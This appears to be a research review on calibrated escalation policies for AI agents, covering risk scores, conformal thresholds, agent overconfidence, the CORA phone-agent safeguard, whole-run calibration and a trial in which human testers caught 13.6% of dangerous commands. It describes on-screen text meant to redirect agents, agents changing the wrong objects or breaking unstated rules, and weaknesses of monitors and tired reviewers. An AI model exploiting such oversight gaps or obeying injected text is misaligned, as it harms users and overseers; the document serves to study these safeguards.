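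Some evidence suggests that real catch rates decline. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), 65% of the code reviewers whose approval rate for agents' work changed noticeably had become more lenient, although better code could explain part of that. Neither result gives the slope an operator would need for the calculation above.

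### Choosing a risk target or minimising cost

An operator can fix the risk target α and accept however many reviews it requires, or put a price on harm and on each review and minimise the total. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that both approaches lead to the same kind of policy, as does a third, which fixes the share of actions allowed without review. If the chance of harm is known exactly, the best policy escalates every action whose expected harm is above a threshold and decides at random whether to escalate those exactly on it. The approaches differ only in where they set the threshold.

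Every risk target therefore implies a price for preventing harm, even if the operator never chose one. In the table above, reducing the executed-harm rate from 0.1% to 0.02% takes 3,000 more reviews, which cost €6,000 and put eight more harmful actions in front of a reviewer. With a perfect reviewer, the firm pays €750 for each accident it prevents. If the reviewer catches a constant 13.6% of harmful actions, it pays about €5,500. The extra reviews are worth their cost only if an accident would cost the firm more than it pays to prevent one.

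A target can also lead to too little review. If 0.5% of invoices are fraudulent, a firm with a 1% target can pay every invoice unchecked. Under the cost rule, an agent making a €4,800 payment should ask for a €2 review whenever the chance of fraud is above 0.04%, or above 0.31% if the reviewer catches only 13.6% of fraud. An average invoice, with a 0.5% chance of fraud, is therefore worth sending even to the weaker reviewer.

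Minimising cost requires someone to put a price on harm. Franc and colleagues note that this is difficult when errors and abstentions are measured in different units, such as leaked medical records and minutes of a reviewer's time. A firm may also leave out harm to other people. A customer or regulator can check a stated harm rate more easily than a firm's private estimate of what an accident costs.

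The cost rule also needs accurate probabilities, unlike a certified threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In one test, Saketos and colleagues had two language models answer each medical exam question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. When all 20 answers matched, the models were right only 79% and 68% of the time. A policy that treated this confidence as the probability of a correct answer incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best policy that learned from experts' corrections.

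The probability of harm is harder to estimate when harm is rare. An operator needs about 15,000 examples of a type of action, none of them harmful, to establish with 95% confidence that its chance of causing harm is below 0.02%. Few firms have that many examples for payments or deletions, so a threshold of 0.02% usually depends on a model's unverified estimate.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives a price for reviews below which a conformal method that sends ambiguous cases to people is cheaper than a classifier tuned to minimise cost. That classifier never sends cases to people, so the comparison doesn't show whether a risk target or a cost rule is the better way to decide when to ask for review.

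The two approaches can also work together. Si, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, minimise the cost of using a cheap and an expensive language model while keeping reliability at a chosen level. They cut costs by up to 30% compared with other cost-saving methods, but their fallback is a larger model, which doesn't tire as a human reviewer does. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes a version with human reviewers. It minimises the combined cost of errors and reviews while keeping the upper confidence bound for each critical type of error below a set limit and the number of reviews within what the staff can handle.

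Sometimes no threshold meets both conditions. If 10% of an agent's actions are harmful and the target for the harm rate among executed actions is 1%, the formula for the minimum escalation rate gives 9.1%. A firm whose staff can review only 5% of actions can't meet that target, no matter which score it uses. It has to hire more reviewers, slow the agent down or have the policy refuse some actions.

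## How well risk scores pick out harmful actions

A useful risk score ranks harmful actions above harmless ones. If the threshold for human approval is set by weighing missed harms against unnecessary reviews, the scores must also match how often harm actually occurs. Researchers measure these two properties separately.

### Ranking and calibration

The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores have 0.5. Most studies measure calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. This is the average gap between the mean score and the actual frequency of the predicted outcome in groups of cases with similar scores, weighted by group size.

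Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions of each of five kinds, and 20 of the 500 are harmful:

| Kind of action (100 of each) | Harmful | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices | 0 | 4% | 50% |
| Running tests | 1 | 4% | 60% |
| Sending messages | 2 | 4% | 70% |
| Making payments | 5 | 4% | 80% |
| Deleting files | 12 | 4% | 90% |

Score A gives every action the average harm rate. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so an operator whose staff can review 100 actions has to pick them at random, which includes four harmful ones on average. Score B is very poorly calibrated, with an error of 0.66, but its AUROC is 0.79, and the 100 actions it scores highest include 12 harmful ones.

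With enough labelled actions, the operator can correct score B by replacing each value with the harm rate observed at that value. No similar adjustment can correct score A. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case close to score A, in which GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, estimated whether code changes it had written were correct. Rescaling its estimates cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but the AUROC was only 0.58, and rescaling couldn't improve it because it doesn't change the order of the estimates.

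A high AUROC can mislead because it averages over the whole ranking. If a score ranks 95% of harmful actions above all harmless actions and the other 5% below them, its AUROC is 0.95. But any threshold that lets even one harmless action run without approval also lets that 5% run.

### Where the score comes from

Many scores start from the agent's confidence and treat low confidence as high risk. The measure of confidence that takes the least compute is the probability that a language model assigns to each token, or piece of text, it writes. Low probabilities can indicate that the agent is unsure, for instance between two similar account numbers, but they are a poor guide to whether it should be making the payment at all. An agent that copies a forged account number from an invoice may assign every digit a probability close to 1.

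The models that Kotte tested were most overconfident on the datasets where they were most often wrong, and their calibration errors ranged from 0.05 to 0.61. Ranking by a score based on token probabilities was also weak, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.62 on seven of the eight datasets and 0.82 on the one where the models extracted structured data.

An agent can also state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model, including one rented from another company, and the estimate can take the whole task into account. But if the agent has misunderstood the task, it bases its estimate on the same misunderstanding.

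Another option is to run the model several times on the same case and measure how often its answers agree. Guesses tend to vary, so low agreement helps reveal them. Agreement was the best score on seven of Kotte's eight datasets, with AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.82. Combining several scores raised the average AUROC by only 0.004.

Agreement between samples fails to reveal errors when the model is confidently wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model repeats it in all of 15 further samples. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two sets of factual questions.

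| Source of the score | Errors that vary between samples | Errors repeated in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's verdict on its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Agreement across samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's internal state | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probes on two different models | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Agreement scores were often worse than guessing at detecting repeated errors. An office agent that mistakes a forged invoice for a genuine one will probably propose the same payment every time and so get a perfect agreement score.

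A probe is a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. The probes in the table, which Tan and colleagues trained on one set of questions and tested on the other, performed best. But a probe needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which a firm that rents its model usually lacks. A probe on a second model helped because different models rarely make the same consistent errors. A larger model from another developer consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that one 14-billion-parameter model consistently got wrong.

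A trained action-risk model, such as the one in *CORA*, scores the action itself. In *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026), a simple statistical model uses nine features of the agent's plan, including its length, its cost, and whether any step is irreversible, deletes something or touches sensitive data. The model can therefore flag a deletion even when the agent is confident that it is safe. Its calibration error was 0.013, but the test cases were synthetic and came from the same templates as its training data. A payment to a fraudster can also have the same features as a payment to a real supplier. On AgentHarm, a benchmark where harmful and harmless requests often use the same tools, adding the learned score to fixed rules brought no improvement.

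A separate reviewing model, like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, can read the user's instructions as well as the action and look for evidence that the agent overlooked. It has the best chance of noticing that an account number differs from last month's, if it can see last month's invoice. But if the reviewer is a copy of the agent, it may make the same mistake.

### Agents that predict their own success

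Kaddour and colleagues tested three models on 100 difficult coding tasks. For each model, one copy did the work and others estimated its chance of success, either before it started or after seeing the result. Some of the copies that saw the result were told to look for bugs first.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted after seeing the result | AUROC before starting | AUROC after seeing the result | AUROC when told to find bugs |
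|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

With only 100 tasks, the differences between the methods could be due to chance, but the overconfidence is too large for chance to explain. None of the AUROCs is high enough to save reviewers much work. Estimates made partway through usually fell as the work went on, but they fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed.

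Asking several models didn't help either. Before starting, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Tan and colleagues found that models from different developers may make different factual errors, but these models may still be similarly overconfident about their own work.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether experience corrects this optimism. They offered models nine small coding contracts in sequence, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, chosen so that the model could complete about half. Every model remained overconfident after seeing its own failures, although some became more selective and earned more. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimated chances of success, so the main fault was in the estimates.

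On longer coding tasks, only four of the ten models that Barkan and colleagues tested were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the start. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they progressed through the tasks. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. But in this study, more capable models weren't reliably better at predicting their own success, except among the Claude models.

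*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) builds a score from the record of a whole task, including how uncertain the early steps were and how confidence changed between steps. An escalation policy can use only the part of that record that comes before the action. Each label also requires a complete run and someone to judge the outcome.

### Asking at the right moment

An agent that notices a gap in its instructions can ask a question before it proposes anything harmful. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 coding and database tasks and gave agents a tool for asking about them. The agents discovered most of the gaps only after starting work.

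With all the facts supplied, four leading models completed 86–91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for missing facts, they completed 5–39%. Their questions covered 14–61% of the missing facts, and only 36–55% of the questions were relevant. On the coding tasks, completion fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. The GPT models mostly started building on a wrong assumption without noticing any gap, and a confidence score gives no warning in that case. The researchers selected tasks that agents could hardly ever complete by guessing, so gaps in ordinary instructions probably cause fewer failures.

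The timing of a question also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld part of an instruction and supplied it at a chosen point in the task. When the missing part was the goal, agents on one benchmark succeeded on 40% of tasks within three attempts if they never learned it, 78% if they learned it 10% of the way through, and 50% if they learned it 30% of the way through. Learning it 70% of the way through no longer helped. Supplying missing input data, such as which file to use, helped until about halfway. The samples were small, with at most 28 combinations of task and model for each kind of information.

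When the agents could decide whether to ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, with its first question coming about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. An operator therefore can't assume the instructions were clear just because an agent asked no questions.

### Training for better confidence

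Training a model only for correct answers can make its confidence less reliable. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning raised a model's average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems from 54% to 62%, but also raised its calibration error from 0.101 to 0.130.

Their alternative interrupts the model's reasoning at several points and makes it answer immediately, several times at each point. A probe estimates the model's confidence at each point. The model earns one reward for a correct final answer. It earns another based on how much higher the probe's average confidence is at points where at least half the answers were right than at the other points. Accuracy again reached 62%, and the calibration error fell to 0.091, slightly below its starting value.

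Wang and colleagues also used these scores with Learn then Test to decide when the model could stop reasoning. Every score they compared met its accuracy targets, but the margin-trained model needed less computation at similar targets. Their main results don't include AUROC, so the evidence for better ranking is indirect. Weighting votes among repeated answers by confidence raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points for the margin-trained model and by 0.4 for the ordinarily trained one. The tests covered mathematics, code, logic and science questions, and none involved agents acting through tools.

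In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent in a text-based simulated environment to state, at every step, its chance of eventually completing the task. The agent earned a higher reward the closer this estimate was to the outcome. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the variant. Hathidara acknowledges that much of this drop came from learning the base rate, because only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts.

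The AUROC over the first three steps improved less, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent became better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. In a second environment, there was some improvement in telling such attempts apart in the early steps. Such a score could help an operator decide which tasks to give to a person from the start, but would be much less useful for finding the one dangerous command in a task the agent can usually do.

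Training can also make agents better at asking questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for relevant questions that covered the missing facts. It asked better questions and completed more tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on. An agent trained with *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of cases. The instructions in that test were vague from the outset, which is probably easier to recognise than a gap that appears midway through a task.

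### Failed tasks and harmful actions

Nearly all the AUROCs above measure how well a score predicts a wrong answer or a failed task. An escalation policy needs an estimate of the chance that an action does harm, which can be very different from the chance of failure. An agent may fail to fix a bug but leave everything as it was, or do harm by completing a task, such as paying a forged invoice.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents completed tasks and how often they kept within the rules, across 20 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. When the instructions left out a rule about which actions or data were off limits, the agents still completed 77.5% of tasks, about the same as with full instructions. But the share of runs that kept within the rules fell from 98.7% to 4.7%, and none of those runs completed the task.

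If an operator had used a perfect prediction of task failure as a risk score, its AUROC for rule-breaking would have been about 0.09, well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Every run that obeyed the rules was unfinished, while most runs that broke them were finished. The agents could not have known some of these rules, so the violations don't show that they ignored instructions. They rarely asked questions, and Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions the agents did ask would have raised compliance only to 9.4%.

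*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring harm. The researchers gave coding agents 69 kinds of routine operations work, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service, with instructions of varying clarity. A program then compared the system before and after each run. In 56–68% of the runs where the agents acted, they changed the wrong object or did more than the task required. They acted almost as often when the wording placed the work on a shared or live system, where a mistake would be hard to undo. An agent's willingness to proceed is therefore poor evidence that a mistake would be easy to undo.

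These rates come from instructions that were mostly written to be vague. The agents also ran without approval prompts or a risk score, so the benchmark doesn't show whether any score would have picked out the harmful runs.

To measure how well a risk score picks out its own agent's harmful actions, a firm has to label many logged actions for harm. Kaddour and colleagues had 27 successes among 100 tasks when they evaluated Claude Opus 4.5's predictions before starting, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC ran from 0.49 to 0.78. If 2% of the agent's actions are harmful, the firm has to label about 1,350 actions to find 27 harmful ones.

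## Experiments with calibrated agents

Most studies of risk scores evaluate only the score, but several research groups have built complete systems that combine an agent, a score and a calibrated threshold. Tests of these systems can reveal problems that neither a proof nor an AUROC would show, such as harm that occurs after the policy escalates an action.

### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, a planner in which a language model directs a robot and asks a person when the next step is unclear. In the main example, a user tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal.

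The model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then picks one by letter, and the probability it assigns to each letter becomes that option's score. Picking a letter avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily on sentence length. Conformal prediction keeps every option that scores above a cutoff, which the researchers set using scenarios with known right answers. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

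The options the robot keeps include the right one with at least the probability the user asked for. If people always choose correctly, the robot therefore completes at least that share of its tasks. Ren and colleagues calibrate on 400 scenarios and set δ to 1%. By their formula, a robot that should complete at least 85% of its tasks then needs a cutoff calibrated for about 89%.

In a task with several steps, each step changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are not exchangeable. KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one case. In calibration, it gives each task the lowest score that the correct option received at any step. A cutoff below this score keeps the correct option at every step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

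KnowNo was tested on simulated and real robots with instructions that were ambiguous about places, numbers, objects or people's preferences. It reached the chosen success levels with 10–24% less human help than competing methods. A follow-up, *LBAP* (2024), treats KnowNo as a basic baseline and adds a measure of whether each step is feasible.

The guarantee weakens if the helper makes mistakes. If the robot asks once in half of its tasks and the helper picks the wrong option a tenth of the time, an 85% guarantee becomes 80%. Like other methods based on a model's confidence, KnowNo can also miss a danger that doesn't make the model uncertain.

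### Checking each action on a phone

Feng and colleagues apply a calibrated threshold to single actions on a phone. Their system, CORA, handles each step as follows:

1. The agent looks at the screen and proposes one action, such as tapping "Send".
2. A second model, the Guardian, reads the user's original request, the screen, the recent history and the proposed action, and gives a risk score between 0 and 1. It treats text on the screen as evidence and never as an instruction.
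3. If the score is above the calibrated threshold, a third model, the Diagnostician, describes the danger and chooses whether to abort the task, ask the user to confirm, or have the agent reflect and try again. Otherwise the action runs.

Feng and colleagues tested the second step by no longer separating the user's request from the text on the screen. At a threshold of 0.7, harmful executions rose from 1.3% to 5.6% of all steps. To stay within a 5% target, the calibration had to lower the threshold from 0.952 to 0.378.

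The benchmark used to test CORA has 150 harmful tasks across 29 apps. In a third of them, the user asks for something harmful. In another third, on-screen text is meant to redirect the agent, and in the rest, the agent is likely to make a dangerous mistake. Another 150 tasks are benign. CORA sent 19.2% of steps to the Diagnostician on the harmful tasks and 0.42% on the benign ones. Escalated steps took 34 seconds on average, compared with 21 seconds for all steps, excluding any wait for a person.

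The system would be pleasant to use with so few interruptions on benign tasks, but the harm figures are less encouraging. The table covers only the harmful tasks. AutoGLM is the phone agent that the researchers added the safeguards to.

| System | Harmful executions as a share of all steps | Harmful executions as a share of executed steps |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 4.37% | 5.34% |
| AutoGLM, no safeguard | 3.58% | 6.42% |
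| AutoGLM with another model as critic | 4.30% | 7.97% |
| AutoGLM with keyword rules | 24.37% | 22.59% |
| GPT-5 mini, no safeguard | 0.40% | 0.34% |

The agent without a safeguard did slightly less harm than CORA by the first measure, which CORA's calibration controls, but more by the second. Some of these figures can't be right as defined. The second column divides the same harmful steps by a smaller number, so it can never be lower than the first, yet it is in the last two rows. Keyword rules that only block actions also can't raise an agent's harm from 3.6% to 24.4% on the same proposals.

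CORA's best-looking result, a "goal achievement rate" of 80% compared with 44% for unprotected AutoGLM, has a similar problem. The formula for this rate counts executed steps rather than achieved goals, so AutoGLM should score 100%, because it has no safeguard and executes every step. The comparisons between systems are therefore weak evidence. On 20 ordinary phone tasks from another benchmark, CORA completed eight and AutoGLM six, a difference that could easily be chance.

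The table can also be used to test the claim that a 1% target means at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. CORA's rate on the harmful tasks would meet a 5% target as a share of all steps, but not as a share of the steps that ran. The gap is small because about four-fifths of steps ran. If the same proportion ran under a 1% target, the target would allow harm in 1.25% of autonomous actions. The guarantee doesn't strictly apply to these tasks, because the researchers wrote them separately from the calibration data.

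### What happened after the gate

Two further tests, each on 1,075 other steps with a 5% target, suggest that most of the escalated actions that CORA's Diagnostician released were harmful. The gate alone let 967 steps run, including 26 harmful ones (2.4% of all steps). After the Diagnostician's decisions, 1,003 steps ran, including 61 harmful ones (5.7% of all steps). These counts are calculated from the published percentages. If both tests used the same steps, as the matching threshold and sample size suggest, the Diagnostician released 36 of the steps that the gate had blocked, and 35 of those were harmful.

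The gate therefore stayed within its target, but the complete system exceeded it. This is the difference between executed harm and total harm, except that here a model takes the reviewer's place. Feng and colleagues also describe the 1,075 steps as both calibration data and a holdout, so it is unclear whether the gate's 2.4% was measured on data not used for calibration.

On MobileRisk, a safety benchmark from another group, CORA interrupted far more often, flagging 76% of risky cases but also 54% of safe ones. Unprotected AutoGLM flagged 44% of risky cases and 26% of safe ones, so CORA caught more risky cases mainly by flagging more cases overall.

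On this benchmark, Feng and colleagues emphasise CORA's F1 score, which combines the share of risky cases found with the share of alarms that were correct. CORA scored 66% and the critic model 19%. But the published rates imply that CORA was tested on 102 risky and 102 safe cases, while the critic was tested on 7 risky and 123 safe ones. On the critic's mix of cases, CORA's detection and false-alarm rates would give an F1 of about 14%.

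### Calibrating the whole run

CORA can miss harm that builds up over several steps, because it judges each one separately. *ToolChain-CRC*, by Opoku and Banahene (2026), calibrates complete runs instead. Its agent retrieves a document, may call a tool and then writes an answer. Each step receives a risk score, and the method combines the scores s₁ to s_T into one score for the run:

run score = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − s_T)

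If the step scores were accurate and failures independent, this formula would give the chance that at least one step fails. Three steps scored 0.1 each give 0.27, and any run with a step scored 0.9 gets at least 0.9. The formula suits short runs better than long ones. A run of 200 steps scored 0.02 each gets 0.98, so a threshold would stop most long tasks, even routine ones. Opoku and Banahene also suggest a weighted average, which avoids this problem but can hide one very risky step among many safe ones.

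The threshold comes from conformal risk control, applied to whole runs instead of individual actions. The loss is 1 if the policy accepts a run in which some step failed. Steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, because only complete runs have to be exchangeable.

In the first simulation, the agent works under stable conditions until retrieval becomes less reliable, tool outputs become noisier and tasks become more complex. The "live" benchmark is a running program that looks up passages from SQuAD, a public collection of reading-comprehension questions, and sometimes calls a counting tool. It also becomes harder halfway through. The target in both is 8%, and the table shows accepted failures as a share of all runs after the change.

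| What the policy calibrates | First simulation: accepted failures | First simulation: runs stopped, whole test | Live benchmark: accepted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 10.4% | 57% | 35.5% |
| Whole run, no adjustment for drift | 1.3% | 64% | 22.9% |
| Whole run, adjusted for drift (full method) | 0.6% | 68% | 5.5% |

A policy that checks only the final answer can miss a wrong document or a faulty tool result earlier in the run. In the simulation, scoring the whole run removed most of these accepted failures, and adjusting for drift helped only a little more. The pattern held over 20 repetitions, where accepted failures averaged 11.0% with final-answer checks, 2.4% with whole-run scoring, and 1.9% with the drift adjustment added. The full method was also much stricter than its target required. With a target of 8%, it stopped 68% of runs and reduced accepted failures to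 0.6%.

Whole-run calibration alone did worse on the live benchmark, accepting failures in 22.9% of runs against a target of 8%. Calibrating on retrieval alone also missed the target, at 14.5%. Only the full method met it, by stopping 86.4% of runs after the change. It accepted the other 13.6%, and accepted failures made up 5.5% of all runs, so about 40% of the runs it accepted had failed. A user who received an answer could hardly rely on it.

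Few policies could have done better under those conditions. Retrieval failed in 91.4% of the later tasks, so any method had to stop at least 83.4% of runs to meet the target. At most 8.6% of runs had no failure, and the good runs that the full method accepted made up 8.1% of all runs, so it stopped hardly any good ones. Separating good runs from bad ones this well is probably easier when the same researchers design both the failures and the checks that detect them. The tools were deterministic, and the program used no commercial language model.

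### A margin too wide to certify anything

The exact guarantee for whole runs disappears once conditions change. *ToolChain-CRC* replaces it with an approximate one that adds a margin to the target:

margin = L × D + √(ln(m/δ) / (2n_eff))

D measures how far current runs differ from the calibration runs, and L is how quickly the failure rate can change as that difference grows. The second term allows for chance, where m is the number of thresholds tried and n_eff is the effective number of calibration runs supporting the decision.

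On one simulated stream, the median margin after the change was 0.675. Adding this to the 8% target gives the theorem's upper bound on accepted failures, 75.5% of runs. But the method stopped 97.7% of runs, so at most 2.3% could have been accepted failures, regardless of drift. Counting the stopped runs therefore gives a bound about thirty times tighter than the theorem's. The observed rate of accepted failures was 0.3%.

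Collecting more runs would not solve this. The audit had an effective sample of about 705 runs, so with 100 thresholds and δ = 5%, the allowance for chance would be only about 7 percentage points, and drift would account for the rest. Even those 7 points would use up most of an 8% target. The estimate of L is also the 90th percentile of the rates of change seen in the calibration data, so a tenth of those rates were higher and it is not a true upper limit. Opoku and Banahene present the margin as a warning that the calibration data no longer fit, and it did rise after the change. An operator could sensibly use it to decide when to recalibrate, but not to justify letting an agent continue.

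### Debating models and paired models

Two papers from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 test similar policies on multiple-choice questions. In both, three language models debate over four rounds, and the policy then acts on their answer or defers to a person.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, average the probabilities that the three models state for each option and apply much the same rule as KnowNo. The system acts if the rule leaves only one option and otherwise escalates. It is meant to catch cases where the models persuade each other of something false. The models agreed on a wrong answer to 586 of 4,158 professional exam questions.

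When set to have a 95% chance of keeping the right option, the method flagged 82% of those wrong agreements. It also flagged 32% of the 3,434 questions on which the models agreed on the right answer, so a reviewer would see more than two correct answers for every wrong one. A plain cutoff, escalating when the average probability is below 95%, did almost as well, flagging 79% of the wrong agreements and 27% of the correct ones.

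The method acted by itself on only 6% of law questions. Its guarantee applies to a debate round chosen in advance, but the tested policy stops at the first round that leaves a single option, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge the guarantee doesn't cover. The guarantee also limits how often the right option is missing across all questions, which is different from how often the system is wrong when it acts.

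In the second paper, *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) seek a guarantee closer to the individual case. Their system compares each debate with the 128, 256 or 512 most similar past ones. It subtracts allowances for chance and for differences between debates from the share of these that reached the right answer, and acts only if the result is high enough. Like any guarantee of this kind, theirs depends on assumptions about how similar debates behave.

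On the four main datasets, the method acted on 28% to 84% of questions, and its wrong actions were 2.3% to 4.4% of all questions. The allowed error was 22% to 38%, and Wang and colleagues highlight that the method used only about a tenth of it. However, acting on every final answer without asking anyone would have produced errors on only 5% to 24% of questions, which was within the allowance on all four datasets. The researchers had also chosen each allowance on training data so that the method would use at most a tenth of it. When they tuned simpler thresholds to act on the same share of questions, accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the method's.

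*Conformal Arbitrage* sends uncertain cases to a second model, and one of its tests pairs a cheap model with an expensive one. The cheap model scores each option, and the method keeps those within a calibrated distance of the top score. If more than one remains, the expensive model chooses among them. On questions about common misconceptions, the cheap model alone was right 56% of the time and the expensive one 83%. With an allowed loss of ten percentage points, the pair was right 77% of the time at two-thirds of the expensive model's cost.

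Calling the expensive model at random, for the same total cost, would have scored about three points lower. With an allowed loss of 25 points, random calls did about one point better than the calibrated rule. The guarantee held both times, but it only limits the loss of accuracy and doesn't ensure that the threshold selects cases well.

### Labels, harm rates and reviewers in the tests

All these tests differ from an office agent's ordinary work in ways that affect their results:

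| Study | What acted | Source of the labels | How common failure or harm was | Who received escalated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Simulated and real robots | Known correct options | Instructions chosen to be ambiguous | A helper assumed to be accurate |
| Feng and colleagues | A phone agent in a sandbox | Mainly a model acting as judge | Half of all tasks | Another model |
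| *ToolChain-CRC*, live benchmark | A program with fixed tools | Automatic checks | At least 91% of later runs | Nobody |
| Wang and colleagues, both papers | Models answering exam questions | Answer keys | 5–34% of final answers | Nobody |
| *Conformal Arbitrage* | Models choosing between given answers | Answer keys and human annotators | Every case in the safety test posed a conflict | A larger model or a fixed rule |

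An answer key is a reliable way to check answers, but labelling actions for harm requires judgement. In CORA's main evaluation, a language model made that judgement. Feng and colleagues told it to answer "no" when the evidence was insufficient, to avoid blocking too much, so the measured harm rates probably leave out some real harm. For planted pop-ups, the model judged whether the agent's written reasoning showed an intention to close or ignore the message, which may differ from what the agent then did. If such labels are wrong, a conformal method will, in the words of *ToolChain-CRC*, "faithfully control the wrong quantity". The recorded attacks that Rahman and colleagues used and the automatic checks in Khosravi and Huo's streams likewise cover only the harm their designers defined.

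The proportion of harmful tasks also affects how useful the interruptions look. With equal numbers of harmful and benign tasks, about 98% of CORA's interruptions came from harmful ones. If only one task in 1,000 were harmful and the interruption rate for each type stayed the same, about 96% of interruptions would come from benign tasks, and a user would have little reason to take any one of them seriously.

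The safety test in *Conformal Arbitrage* also uses a very selective set of prompts. It keeps 3,552 of about 90,000, and for each one, the more helpful of the two answers is also the more harmful.

None of the tests measured what a real reviewer does with an escalated action. In *Conformal Arbitrage*'s safety test, the "reviewer" is a rule that reads the annotators' severity labels and always picks the safer answer. CORA's intervention score counts a request for confirmation as correct whenever the screen contains text meant to redirect the agent, whether or not a user would have refused. For an agent's own mistakes, it counts only "reflect" as correct. By that standard, CORA was wrong to ask the user before a one-tap purchase, although Feng and colleagues present this as a success and an operator would probably want a person to decide.

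CORA's results give some idea of how much a weak reviewer would matter. When Feng and colleagues replaced the Diagnostician with simple rules, 95 harmful steps ran instead of the 26 that the gate let through, so the gate must have blocked at least 69 harmful steps. If people had reviewed those steps and caught only 13.6% of them, the rate Anthropic measured among its testers, about 60 would have run. In total, harmful steps would then have made up at least 8% of all steps, against a target of 5%.

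## Experiments with human reviewers

The 13.6% catch rate comes from a trial Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced auto mode as the default in Claude Code. The trial measured how well people judge the actions that reach them. Psychologists have studied similar tasks for decades, and their results help show why the rate was so low and whether asking for approval less often could raise it.

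### Anthropic's trial

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts as they went. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the prompt's text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Anthropic also measured how many of the same commands auto mode's classifier blocked.

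| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 (89%) |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 (11%) |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

If an operator sent every command this classifier flags to a person, and reviewers performed as they did in the trial, they would stop 137 of the 937 dangerous commands it flags, or 13% of all dangerous commands. Blocking every flagged command would stop 89%, and also having a person review the commands the classifier allows would raise that only to 89.6%. The testers caught 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier caught but 5% of those it missed, so the ones it missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

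Blocking commands outright also stops some harmless ones, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the trial. That number matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands.

Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts, but this drop is weaker evidence of fatigue than it seems. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, people who click through prompts quickly may have been more likely to see the command late, which would produce some of the decline without fatigue.

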